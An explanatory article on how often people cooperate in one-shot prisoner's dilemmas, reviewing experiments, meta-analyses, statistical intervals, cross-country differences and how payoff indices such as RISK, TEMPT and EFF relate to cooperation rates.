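# How often people cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, and what that means for choosing to cooperate

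## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma and what a cooperation rate measures

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried out a game of this kind in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners so that an audience of psychologists could follow the game. In his story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers to free either one who confesses while the other stays silent.

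Many people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once, though nobody would if people cared only about their own earnings. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) had 1,609 online workers each play one of eight versions of the game once for money. Between 47% and 64% cooperated, depending on the version. The share of players in a given study who cooperate is called the cooperation rate, written c.

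### The payoffs and the case for defecting

Four payoffs define the game. T (for "temptation") goes to a player who defects against a cooperator, and S (for "sucker") to the cooperator on the other side. Two cooperators get R each, the reward, and two defectors get P each, the punishment. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A standard example sets T = $5, R = $3, P = $1 and S = $0, which gives a player these earnings:

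| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $3 (R) | $0 (S) |
| **Defect** | $5 (T) | $1 (P) |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns $3 and defecting earns $5, so defecting is better by $2. If the other player defects, cooperating earns nothing and defecting earns $1, so defecting is better by $1. For a player who wants money, defecting is therefore what game theorists call a dominant choice, one that does better than the alternative whatever the other player does. But the other player faces the same payoffs and can reason the same way. If both follow this reasoning, they earn $1 each, when they could have had $3 each by cooperating.

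According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, each player needs to know only their own payoffs for the argument to work. Neither has to assume that the other is rational or selfish, or even understands the rules. But supposing that the other player is going to cooperate means holding their choice fixed while the chooser's own choice varies, and some philosophers reject that step.

Many researchers add a further condition, 2R > T + S, which the standard example meets because 6 is more than 5. If T were $10 and the other payoffs stayed the same, defecting would still be dominant, but a cooperator and a defector would earn $10 between them, against $6 for two cooperators. Two people who played this game repeatedly would do best to take turns defecting, for an average of $5 each per round. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) give this as the reason for the condition in *On the Determinants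 of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Players who meet only once cannot take turns, but if each independently cooperates with a probability of two in three, each can expect about $3.67, more than the $3 they would get if both cooperated. A defector in such a game might therefore be aiming for the best outcome for the pair, which makes the cooperation rate hard to interpret.

Published games often break the rule. The economist Friederike Mengel pooled 73 games that people had played once or against changing partners. Gächter and colleagues checked these games and found that 66 satisfied T > R > P > S, but only 36 satisfied both conditions.

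### What makes a study one-shot

In the strictest design, each participant makes one choice, with an anonymous partner and no later meeting. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) used this design in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, with 348 people in a classroom at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Everyone picked "A" or "B". The experimenters then paired people at random, without revealing the pairs, and paid them in dollars at the end of the session.

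Players who will meet again can reward cooperation and punish defection, which changes their incentives. If the game has no fixed end, two entirely selfish players can sustain cooperation because each fears how the other would respond to defection. Experimenters imitate this by letting chance decide after each round whether another follows. If both players know the number of rounds, selfish players should in theory defect throughout. The last round is an ordinary one-shot game, so both defect there, which leaves nothing to protect in the round before it, and so on back to the start. But even a small suspicion that the partner will return cooperation can make it profitable to cooperate early on. Cooperation in repeated play may therefore be plain self-interest. John Nash made a related point about the first prisoner's dilemma experiment, in which Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a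 hundred rounds. He wrote to them that although the pair cooperated in some rounds, this did not show that defecting would be irrational in a game played once.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, measured how much repeated play with the same partner affects cooperation. Thirty students at the University of Iowa played two ten-round games, each against a fixed partner, and cooperated 52% of the time in one and 57% in the other. Another forty played twenty games, each against a new partner. They cooperated 38% of the time over the first ten games and 22% over the last ten.

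That decline is a reason for caution about a very common design, in which people play many games against changing strangers. Such sessions are cheap because one group yields hundreds of choices, and economists routinely report the results as one-shot play. One problem is that a defection can lead the victim to defect on somebody else, and so on until someone defects on the player who started it. A far-sighted player might cooperate to avoid that. Cooper and colleagues prevented this by matching players so that nobody could meet a person whom their own earlier choices had affected, even indirectly. The other problem is learning, which no matching scheme removes as long as players see their results. By the twentieth game, a player has seen how nineteen partners behaved. In an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller that Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) describe, the group playing against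 strangers played 200 one-shot games. Dal Bó and Fréchette, who pooled the data of 15 papers, estimate that as players gain experience, cooperation falls in games with no future and rises in games that will probably continue.

Gächter and colleagues also used a middle design in a separate study. Each person played eight different games and received money for one randomly drawn game. They heard no results until the end, so they could not learn about the others as they played. But they could compare the games and might have felt that the experimenter wanted them to react to the differences, so the researchers repeated the exercise with the 1,609 workers who played only once.

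Even the strictest design controls only what happens during the experiment. Charness and colleagues suggest that participants may bring habits from ordinary life, where people usually meet again.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

In the version of the Charness game with T = $7, R = $5, P = $2 and S = $1, 50.6% of the 83 students cooperated. This rate, c, describes only those students playing with those payoffs. As an estimate of how often similar students would cooperate in the same game, it has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 61%.

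The expected cooperation, p, is the probability a player gives to the other player cooperating, which is different from the cooperation rate. Each player has their own p, and it can be badly wrong. After the choices were in, Charness and colleagues asked everyone to guess the percentage who had cooperated, and paid $3 for a guess within five points. The average guess in this version was 47.7%, very close to the actual rate, but cooperators guessed 64.6% on average and defectors guessed 30.4%. Players may have cooperated because they expected others to, or they may have expected others to choose as they did, a tendency psychologists call social projection. Charness and colleagues think both are likely.

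(Researchers do not all ask for the same belief, either. Charness and colleagues asked about the whole room, while Gächter and colleagues asked for the chance that one particular partner would cooperate.)

If a player knows c, knows that the partner is drawn at random from the same pool, and knows nothing else relevant, then p should equal c. Further information can make p differ from c, such as a glimpse of the partner or a suspicion that this group differs from the one in the study.

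The last quantity is the probability that the other player cooperates given one's own choice. It has two values: p(C|C) if one cooperates and p(C|D) if one defects. If the choices are independent, both equal p. The results of Cooper and colleagues give rough estimates of both among strangers. The last ten rounds of their changing-partner sessions had 200 pairings: 13 of two cooperators, 124 of two defectors and 63 of one each. Cooperators therefore met a cooperator 29% of the time, and defectors did so 20% of the time. This is weak evidence of a link between the two choices, because by a simple test chance alone would produce a gap of this size about one time in five. The pairing itself also gives no reason to expect a link, since players were matched without regard to their choices.

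If there is a link, it is that someone unsure whether most people cooperate might reasonably treat their own inclination as a small piece of evidence about what others will do. If they know c exactly and their partner is drawn at random, their inclination gives them no further evidence about what that partner will do.

Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether a player should treat their own choice as evidence of what the partner will do. Causal theorists judge an act by its effects. Since one player's choice doesn't affect the other's, they use the same p for both acts, and defecting earns more money at every value of p. Evidential theorists judge an act by what one should expect on learning that one has done it. They use p(C|C) to calculate the expected payoff of cooperating and p(C|D) for defecting, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the gap between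 the two probabilities is wide enough. In the extreme case, the partner is an exact replica of the player, and the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Douglas Hofstadter extends this reasoning to rational strangers with superrationality, the view that rational players in a symmetric game should assume they will all make the same choice.

### Dollars and what players value

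The payoffs in the table are amounts of money, and Gächter and colleagues deliberately make no claim about how these earnings relate to what people want. A player may want the other player to do well, dislike cheating, or hate being cheated.

Cooper and colleagues model this as a "warm glow", a bonus that a player feels for having cooperated, whatever the other does. Their game had T = 1,000, R = 800, P = 350 and S = 0, in points that bought chances of winning a dollar. Defecting gains 200 points against a cooperator and 350 against a defector. So defecting remains dominant for a player whose warm glow is worth less than 200 points, and cooperating is dominant for one whose glow is worth more than 350. A player in between is a conditional cooperator, who prefers to do whatever the other does. For that player the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and the better choice depends on p, the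 probability that the other cooperates. With a glow worth 300 points, cooperating is better when p is above one third.

(The trick depends on the payoffs. In the standard example defecting gains more against a cooperator, $2, than against a defector, $1. A fixed glow worth $1.50 would there produce the odd character who cooperates only with defectors. Real conditional cooperators presumably care about something other than a flat bonus.)

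The cooperation rate c is therefore not the share of cooperative people. Cooper and colleagues sorted their forty players by what each did most of the time, and over the last ten rounds they classed 12.5% as altruists and 85% as egoists. The egoists still cooperated in about 14% of their choices, which the researchers attributed to mistakes. Because there were so many more egoists, these choices made up slightly over half of all the cooperation in the data. They may not all have been mistakes, but a rate of 22% alone doesn't show whether a few people cooperate consistently or many cooperate occasionally.

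### Related games

Some of the best evidence comes from variants of the prisoner's dilemma. In the sequential version, one player chooses first and the other sees that choice before responding. David Hume described it in the eighteenth century with two farmers: "Your corn is ripe today; mine will be so tomorrow." If the farmer who is helped first is selfish, he will not return the help, and the other, foreseeing this, does not offer it. This version is useful to researchers because the second player already knows what the first chose, and so does not have to estimate p, the probability that the other player cooperates.

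The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Suppose four people have $10 each and can put any of it into a common pool, which the experimenter triples and divides equally. Each dollar put in returns only 75 cents to the person who gave it, so each person earns more by keeping the money, whatever the others do. Yet each leaves with $30 if all four give everything, and only $10 if no one gives.

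In a threshold vote, the benefit arrives all at once, when enough people take part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example in which 25 people support a proposal that needs 13 votes, and voting is a small nuisance to each of them. A supporter should vote if exactly 12 others do, because that vote decides the outcome, and should otherwise stay home. Staying home is therefore not quite dominant, and even a purely selfish supporter needs some idea of how many others will vote.

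In the two-player game, a selfish player who regards the choices as independent doesn't need to know the cooperation rate c, because defecting gives them a higher payoff whether c is 5% or 95%. A conditional cooperator does need to know it, and so may someone who treats their own decision as evidence about the other player's.

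## Average cooperation rates across experiments

When American strangers play a prisoner's dilemma once, about half of them cooperate. Liu, Spadaro and colleagues (2026), in *The belief in a decline in cooperation in the USA and China*, pooled 112 US studies in which strangers played one round and could only cooperate or defect. They grouped the studies by date, around 1960, 1970 and so on up to 2020, and the pooled rate was between 46% and 57% in every group. The two groups with the most studies, around 2000 and 2010, had rates of 52% and 55%. Chinese players cooperated less, at 44% around 2010 and 41% around 2020, though those figures come from only 20 and 10 studies.

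### The large collections of studies

Liu and colleagues took their studies from the Cooperation Databank, described in *The Cooperation Databank* (2022). Spadaro, Tiddi and colleagues built it from 2,636 studies conducted between 1958 and 2017, with 356,283 participants in 78 societies. They searched for work in English, Chinese and Japanese, including working papers and doctoral dissertations. A study qualified if its participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game or a resource dilemma, in which a group draws on a shared stock that partly regrows. Most of the large syntheses since 2022 use this databank, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

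Two reviews independent of that effort cover only prisoner's dilemmas. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviewed experiments from 1958 to 1992 and concluded that pure self-interest usually predicts the results badly. For example, it gets the direction of the effect of monetary stakes wrong, and it predicts that the content of the instructions won't affect choices, which it did. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) covered 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. It analyzed one-shot and finitely repeated games separately and found that different features of the payoffs best explain cooperation in each, which is a good reason not to pool them.

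The biggest syntheses pool one-shot and repeated games. *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) analysed 660 cooperation rates from 511 US studies, run between 1956 and 2017 with 63,342 participants. It included both prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, as long as the players were strangers with an average age of 18 to 28. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, it estimated that cooperation was about three percentage points lower in repeated games than in one-shot games, with a margin of error that just reaches zero.

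The choice of games seems to matter more in China. *Changes in Cooperation Among Strangers in Chinese Society* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average cooperation rate of 51% (95% confidence interval 49% to 52%) across 254 studies from 1999 to 2019. More than two thirds of its 302 rates came from public goods games, and more than half from repeated play. In the Chinese one-shot prisoner's dilemmas that Liu and colleagues pooled, the rate was seven to ten percentage points lower.

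### Very large single studies

In *Women are slightly more cooperative than men* (2018), Valerio Capraro analysed one-shot games played by 7,322 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a crowd-work site where many online experiments recruit paid participants. He found that 49.7% of women and 45.2% of men cooperated. If the sample had about as many women as men, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times.

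Other researchers have often found no difference between the sexes, as one would expect if the gap is this small. A study needs about 3,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 4.5 points. Mengel found no gender difference on average, although women cooperated more than the average man when cooperating carried little risk and less when it carried a lot. Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues found no relation between a sample's cooperation rate and its share of men. But their margin of error includes differences of up to about seven points in either direction between all-male and all-female samples, so their result is consistent with Capraro's gap.

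Two international studies had even more participants, but they measured something slightly different. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021), Romano, Sutter and colleagues had 18,411 people make twelve decisions each, always with a new partner and without learning the result. Each player started with 10 units and could give any number to the partner, and the researchers doubled whatever was given. If both gave everything, they ended with 20 each, and if neither gave anything, they kept 10 each. If only one gave everything and the other gave nothing, the giver ended with nothing and the partner with 30. On average, people gave 41.5% of their units. This isn't quite a cooperation rate as in the two-option game, because the same average could come from 41.5% of people giving everything or from everyone giving about four units.

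In *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (2025), Andre, Boneva and colleagues used the Gallup World Poll, a survey of national samples, to have more than 50,000 people in 125 countries make one decision. Each person was paired with someone from their own country and chose whether to cooperate, which cost them money. If both partners cooperated, the researchers donated to a climate charity. Worldwide, 69% cooperated, far above the usual rate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. But judged by the players' own earnings, this game is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the gain from mutual cooperation went to the charity instead of the players. Anyone who cares enough about the donation would also want to cooperate whenever their partner does.

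The table sets these figures beside three smaller experiments from the previous section.

| Source | Players | Payment | Year | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, United States | 112 one-shot studies | Varied | 1958–2017 | 46–57%, by period |
| Liu and colleagues, China | 29 one-shot studies | Varied | Mostly since 2000 | 41–44% around 2010 and 2020 |
| Yuan, Wu and colleagues | 29,249 people in China, one-shot and repeated games | Varied | 1999–2019 | 51% |
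| Capraro | 7,322 MTurk workers | Money | Published 2018 | 49.7% of women, 45.2% of men |
| Gächter and colleagues | 1,609 online workers | Money | Published 2024 | 47–64%, by payoffs |
| Charness and colleagues | 83 US students, one version of the payoffs | Money | Published 2016 | 51% |
| Cooper and colleagues | 40 US students, a new partner each game | Chances of winning a dollar | Published 1996 | 38% in games 1–10, 22% in games 11–20 |
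| Romano and colleagues | 18,411 people in 42 nations | Hypothetical, except for some players in three nations | 2018 | 41.5% of units given |
| Andre and colleagues | Over 50,000 people in 125 countries | A chance of real money | 2021–2022 | 69%, with the gain going to charity |

Using hypothetical payments probably had little effect on Romano's result. In Brazil, India and Poland, the researchers randomly assigned people to play for real or hypothetical money and found no significant difference in how much they gave.

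### How a meta-analysis reaches its average

A meta-analysis combines many studies into one estimate. Yuan, Wu and colleagues describe a procedure typical of this field. They first reduce each study, or each condition within a study, to a single cooperation rate. In a two-option game, this is the share of choices that were cooperative. In a game where people can give part of a sum, it is the average share given, so an average gift of $4 out of $10 counts as 40%.

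They then convert each rate p into its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). The logit is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below. Logits are easier to average than percentages because they aren't limited to a range of 0 to 100. Near 50%, a change of 0.1 in the logit corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points.

The next step is to weight the studies. If a proportion p of the n people in a study cooperate, chance gives the logit a variance of about 1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)), which shrinks as n grows. Suppose that 60 of 100 people cooperate in one study and 400 of 1,000 in another. The logits are 0.405 and −0.405, and the variances are 0.042 and 0.0042. If the two results differed only by chance, the larger study should count ten times as much, and the combined estimate would be 42%.

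But there is no reason to expect two experiments with different payoffs, instructions and players to share one underlying rate. Meta-analysts in this field therefore use a random-effects model, which gives every study its own true rate and estimates the variance of those rates, written τ² (tau squared). The model adds τ² to each study's sampling variance before setting the weights. For the US data, Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues estimate a τ² of 0.42, of which 0.33 is variance between results from the same study and 0.09 is variance between studies. With that value, the two variances in the example become 0.46 and 0.42, so the two studies count almost equally and the combined estimate is just under 50%.

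This is why a study as large as Capraro's does not settle the average cooperation rate. Its large sample gives a very precise estimate for Capraro's own games, but little information about games with other payoffs and other kinds of players.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

Each cooperation rate in the US dataset comes from 96 people on average. If the true rate were 50% in every experiment, samples of that size would nearly always give rates between 40% and 60%. The actual rates vary far more. Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues attribute about 95% of the variation to real differences and the rest to sampling error, even after removing seven extreme outliers, all with cooperation rates of 93% or more.

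Because cooperation rates vary so widely across studies, it is important to distinguish the confidence interval, which shows how precisely the studies estimate the average, from the prediction interval, which shows where the rate in a new study is likely to fall. For example, if the average is 50% (a logit of zero) and τ² is 0.42, the US value, the 95% prediction interval runs from about 22% to 78%, ignoring uncertainty in the average.

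The average of the 660 rates has a standard error of about 0.027 logits, so its 95% confidence interval is ±0.05 logits, or a cooperation rate of about 49% to 51%.

For the prediction interval, the variance of the true rates has to go in as well:

√(0.42 + 0.027²) ≈ 0.65, and 1.96 × 0.65 ≈ 1.27

Converted from logits of −1.27 and 1.27, the prediction interval runs from 22% to 78%, so a new experiment could easily have a true rate anywhere in that range, even though the average is known to within about one percentage point. If the new experiment has 96 players, sampling error widens the range for the observed rate to about 21–79%. Another thousand studies would narrow the confidence interval but barely change the prediction interval, since almost all of its width comes from τ².

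(The calculation assumes that the true logits follow a bell curve. It also covers one-shot and repeated games of both kinds, so for one-shot prisoner's dilemmas alone the interval may be narrower. The eight versions that Gächter and colleagues ran on similar online workers still spanned 17 points.)

Some of the spread arises because experimenters vary the payoffs and sometimes let players talk or punish each other. But the recorded features of the experiments don't explain much of it. When Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues accounted for the year, share of men, group size, payoffs, repetition, number of options, communication and punishment, τ² fell only from 0.42 to 0.39. The prediction interval would shrink to about 23% to 77%. *Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2025) used 2,340 rates from around the world and a longer list of features that also covered payment, deception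 and whether the study ran online. Those features explained about 13% of the variation.

The remaining variation between experiments is hard to explain. It may come partly from the exact wording, how well people understood the rules, or what they thought the experimenter wanted. An earlier study with the same payoffs and similar players is probably a much better guide to the rate in a particular game than the average across all experiments.

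### Testing for publication bias

An average can also mislead if researchers or journals hold back certain results. Researchers usually worry that small studies get published only when their results are striking, while large ones get published regardless. Published small studies would then have systematically different results from large ones. Researchers look for this with a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its size. If nothing is missing, the results should spread evenly around the average, widely for small studies and narrowly for large ones. Researchers also test for this by regressing the cooperation rate on sample size.

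In the US data, the cooperation rate was about one percentage point higher for each additional hundred participants in a study, but the relation was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). In the worldwide data of Jin and colleagues, the relation was significant (p = 0.02) but about half as strong, and it explained 0.2% of the variation. Both teams concluded that there was little publication bias. If small studies distort the averages at all, they lower them slightly.

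That conclusion seems right because most of these experiments compare conditions, such as play with and without punishment, and a paper's success depends on the difference between them. Few authors would leave a study unpublished because 40% cooperated overall instead of 55%. The regression is weaker evidence, because large studies also differ from small ones in who takes part and how, and because it would miss a bias that affected studies of every size equally.

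### Whether cooperation has fallen or risen

Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues found a small rise in Americans' cooperation with strangers, contrary to a common belief that it has declined. After adjusting for the features of the studies, they estimated that the logit of the cooperation rate rose by 0.005 a year (confidence interval 0.001 to 0.009), which comes to seven or eight percentage points over 61 years. The date of a study alone explains about 2% of the variation between rates.

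The adjustment matters because the experiments changed over time. Balliet, Spadaro and colleagues used the Databank to trace the field's history. They report that early researchers mostly ran repeated games between fixed partners, and that many participants were psychology students. One-shot games became much more common from the 1990s, and later samples were larger, with older participants and a more even balance of men and women. A simple comparison of cooperation rates in 1965 and 2015 would partly reflect these changes.

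The shape of the rise is also uncertain. When the US team let the trend bend at three points in time, cooperation increased from 1968 to 1999 and then stayed flat until 2013. With four bends, no single period showed a significant change, and the team settled on a straight line.

The rise is hard to see in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The pooled US rates from Liu and colleagues, from studies around 1960 to studies around 2020, are 51%, 46%, 57%, 54%, 52%, 55% and 53%. Each rate includes studies from up to eight years on either side, so neighbouring rates share some studies. The Databank's coverage ends in 2017, so the last rate describes the mid-2010s. The first three rates rest on six or seven studies each, and individual studies vary so much that an average of six could easily be 13 points too high or too low. The rates are therefore consistent with a rise of seven points or with no change.

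Yuan, Wu and colleagues estimate that cooperation rose more steeply in China, from 44% in 1999 to 53% in 2019, or from 33% to 45% after adjusting for the features of the games. This estimate also pools different games, and there is no such rise among the few one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in the Databank.

### Differences between countries

Researchers disagree about how much cooperation varies between countries. Spadaro, Graf and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, analysed 1,506 studies from 70 societies and found that, after adjusting for ten features of the studies, cooperation varied very little between societies. Sorting the societies into cultural groups explained none of that variation. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they compared 41 American states.

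Andre and colleagues object that 85% of those studies used students, 80% used Western samples, and the analysts had to correct statistically for widely different procedures. Their own survey gave everyone the same decision. National cooperation rates ranged from 28% to 92%, a much wider range than chance would produce. Cooperation was higher in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.62 between the national rate and the logarithm of GDP per person. This is a strong objection to the meta-analysis, but the range could partly reflect how people in different countries feel about climate charities. The researchers do show, however, that their measure correlates with blood donation, vaccination and behaviour in other cooperation experiments.

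Romano and colleagues also used one procedure everywhere, with a game much closer to the standard dilemma, and found a far narrower range. Average giving ran from 33.8% of units in Japan to 49.5% in Bolivia. The standard deviation between the 42 national averages is under four points, compared with about 16 points between American studies (τ² = 0.42). The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Countries do differ, but two typical countries differ much less than two typical experiments do, and a meta-analysis with only a handful of studies from most countries would have trouble detecting the difference between countries.

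Americans fairly consistently cooperate more than Chinese and Japanese people in these experiments. In Romano's study, Americans gave 48.3% of their units, compared with 35.8% for the Chinese and 33.8% for the Japanese. In the one-shot studies that Liu and colleagues pooled, the American cooperation rate is 11 or 12 points higher than the Chinese rate. In *An experimental study of intra- and international cooperation*, Chinese students who played a single round cooperated less often than American students. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), 41% of Japanese players cooperated with a human partner, compared with 49% in an earlier American sample. That difference was not statistically significant, with only about a hundred people in each group, but its direction and rough size are similar to the others.

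## How the payoffs change the cooperation rate

Some of the variation between experiments comes from the payoffs. Charness and colleagues ran four versions of their classroom game, changing only R, the reward for mutual cooperation. T was $7, P was $2 and S was $1, and each student played one version once. The cooperation rate was 23% when R was $3, 34% at $4, 51% at $5 and 60% at $6.

This result doesn't clearly show what the students were responding to. A higher R makes mutual cooperation better compared with mutual defection, but it also shrinks the gain from defecting against a cooperator, from $4 when R is $3 to $1 when R is $6. The two versions with the least cooperation also don't meet the condition 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation wasn't clearly the best outcome for the pair.

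### RISK, TEMPT, EFF and the K-index

To keep these incentives apart, Mengel uses three indices:

- RISK = (P − S)/P is the loss from cooperating with a defector, as a share of P.
- TEMPT = (T − R)/T is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, as a share of T.
- EFF = (R − P)/R, short for efficiency, is what each player loses when both defect instead of both cooperating, as a share of R.

In the standard example (T = $5, R = $3, P = $1, S = $0), RISK is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, TEMPT is (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4, and EFF is (3 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.67.

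An older measure, the K-index, combines all four payoffs into one number. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport proposed it in 1967. It is (R − P)/(T − S), which equals 2/5 = 0.4 in the standard example. The higher it is, the more cooperation one should expect.

Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves all four indices unchanged, so they are the same whether the game is played in cents or dollars. Adding a fixed sum to every payoff changes RISK, TEMPT and EFF. If each player in the standard example also gets $4 for turning up, and that money counts as part of the payoffs, RISK drops from 1 to 0.2 and EFF from 0.67 to 0.29, while K stays at 0.4. Many experimenters pay such a fee, so comparing studies by RISK, TEMPT or EFF is somewhat unreliable.

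Another weakness of the K-index is that very different games can have the same value. *The role of game riskiness on the expectation-cooperation link in social dilemmas* (Ng, Au and Lai, 2024) gives two examples with K = 0.17. In the first, T = 35, R = 30, P = 25 and S = 5, so defecting gains 5 against a cooperator and 20 against a defector. In the second, T = 35, R = 15, P = 10 and S = 5, so the two gains are reversed. Someone who expects the partner to cooperate therefore gives up much less by cooperating in the first game. Across three studies, Ng and colleagues found that people's expectations about their partners had a stronger effect on cooperation in games like the first.

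### Why changing only R or P is not enough

Of Mengel's indices, T affects only TEMPT and S affects only RISK, but R and P each affect two. In the Charness experiment, raising R from $3 to $6 increased EFF from 0.33 to 0.67 and reduced TEMPT from 0.57 to 0.14, while RISK stayed at 0.5. The change in either EFF or TEMPT could explain the rise in cooperation.

Engel and Zhurakhovska (2016), in *When is the Risk of Cooperation Worth Taking?*, varied P instead. Each participant played 11 games that differed only in P, with no feedback between games, and people cooperated less as P rose. But a higher P both raises RISK and lowers EFF, so either change could explain the drop. Charness and colleagues also warn that having each person make all 11 choices can produce spurious effects.

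An experiment on MTurk varied the ratio of benefit to cost. Each of 308 workers received 10 cents and could give any part of it to a partner, who received the gift multiplied by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10. Workers had to answer every question about the rules correctly before playing, and each played once, with one multiplier. If the multiplier is k and people give all or nothing, then in cents T = 10k + 10, R = 10k, P = 10 and S = 0. RISK is therefore always 1, TEMPT is 1/(k + 1) and EFF is 1 − 1/k. Raising the multiplier from 2 to 10 cuts TEMPT from 0.33 to 0.09 and raises EFF from 0.5 to 0.9, so this design can't separate their effects either.

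The average gift grew by about 2.4% of the 10 cents each time the multiplier went up by one. A higher multiplier moved people from giving nothing to giving everything. Across all multipliers, 22% gave nothing, 52% gave everything and 19% gave exactly half, and the share giving half didn't change with the multiplier. About a quarter of the people who gave half said they wanted to be fair, although giving half doesn't generally give both players equal earnings in this game. Some people seem to follow a rule of thumb and pay little attention to the payoffs.

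### Mengel's pooled games

The 73 games that Mengel pooled have payoffs that differ in many ways at once. She ran a regression, which finds the weights on the three indices that best reproduce the games' cooperation rates. Gächter and colleagues reran it and got the same result:

c = 0.370 − 0.255 × RISK + 0.003 × TEMPT + 0.291 × EFF

If RISK goes from 0 to 1, the estimated cooperation rate drops by about 25 percentage points, whereas TEMPT makes practically no difference. Mengel concluded that RISK best explains the variation in one-shot games. In a post on the London School of Economics business blog, she argues that this is good news about human nature, because people fail to cooperate more often from worry about being exploited than from greed. Her example is the game show *Golden Balls*, in which two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. Someone who splits against a stealer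 gets nothing, but would also have got nothing by stealing. Splitting therefore carries no risk, and finalists split surprisingly often.

But in that show P equals S, so a player whose opponent defects gets the same payoff either way, and the game isn't strictly a prisoner's dilemma. P also equals S in some of the 73 games, and S is higher than P in two others. When Gächter and colleagues removed the seven games that fail T > R > P > S, the weight on RISK shrank from −0.255 to −0.142. When they also required 2R > T + S, which left 36 games, it was −0.045 and no longer statistically significant. In the 30 games that meet only the first condition, it was −0.178. They suggest that when T + S is larger than 2R, some people cooperate because the pair's combined payoff is highest when one player gets T and the other gets S, and a higher S (which means a lower RISK) makes that result more appealing.

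This is a good reason to doubt the RISK effect, but it doesn't rule it out. With only 36 games, the 95% confidence interval for the weight runs from about −0.30 to 0.21, which includes Mengel's original estimate. The games also came from experiments with different instructions, and their payoffs were not chosen to separate the indices.

### Experiments that vary the indices separately

Gächter and colleagues therefore ran their own studies, using only games that meet both conditions. In a preliminary experiment, 62 students at the University of Nottingham each played 15 games and learned no results until the end. The cooperation rate ranged from 37% to 77% across the games. It correlated strongly with EFF (0.90) and was unrelated to RISK.

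Three of these games differed only in P, with T at £12, R at £10.80 and S at zero. The cooperation rate was 44% when P was £8, 55% when it was £4.80 and 77% when it was 20p. Lowering P reduces what a player loses by cooperating with a defector, but that may not be why cooperation rose, because raising S reduces the same loss and made no consistent difference. When the researchers kept P at £4.80 and raised S from zero to £4.60, cooperation rose from 55% to 65% in one set of games and fell from 60% to 53% in another.

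The main experiments used eight games, one for each combination of low and high index values. All eight were given to 162 Nottingham students and 160 MTurk workers, though 39 of the workers dropped out. Another 1,609 MTurk workers were given one game each.

| Game | T | R | P | S | RISK | TEMPT | EFF | K | Students, eight games | MTurk, eight games | MTurk, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
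| 1 | 600 | 500 | 200 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 2 | 600 | 500 | 200 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 3 | 800 | 500 | 200 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 4 | 800 | 500 | 200 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 5 | 600 | 500 | 400 | 180 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| 6 | 600 | 500 | 400 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
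| 7 | 800 | 500 | 400 | 180 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| 8 | 800 | 500 | 400 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

The payoffs are in tokens. In the one-game study, 250 tokens were worth a dollar. Averaging over the games gives the effect of moving each index from its low value to its high one, in percentage points:

| Index | Students, eight games | MTurk, eight games | MTurk, one game |
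|---|---|---|---|
| RISK, 0.55 to 0.90 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| TEMPT, 0.17 to 0.38 | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| EFF, 0.20 to 0.60 | +10 | +5 | +8 |

RISK made no significant difference in any group. The researchers' explanation is that RISK matters only to people who expect their partner to defect, most of whom want to defect anyway.

TEMPT had a large effect on people who played all eight games and no effect on those who played only one. Gächter and colleagues suggest that people noticed the changes in T only when they could compare games. An experiment by T. K. Ahn, Elinor Ostrom and colleagues fits this pattern, since their participants played several games and were affected more by temptation than by risk. Before the one-game study, *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gaechter, Lee and Sefton, 2020) reported that temptation had the largest effect and that curbing it was the best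 way to improve cooperation. Because the one-game results differed, the researchers' later paper recommends increasing the benefits of mutual cooperation instead.

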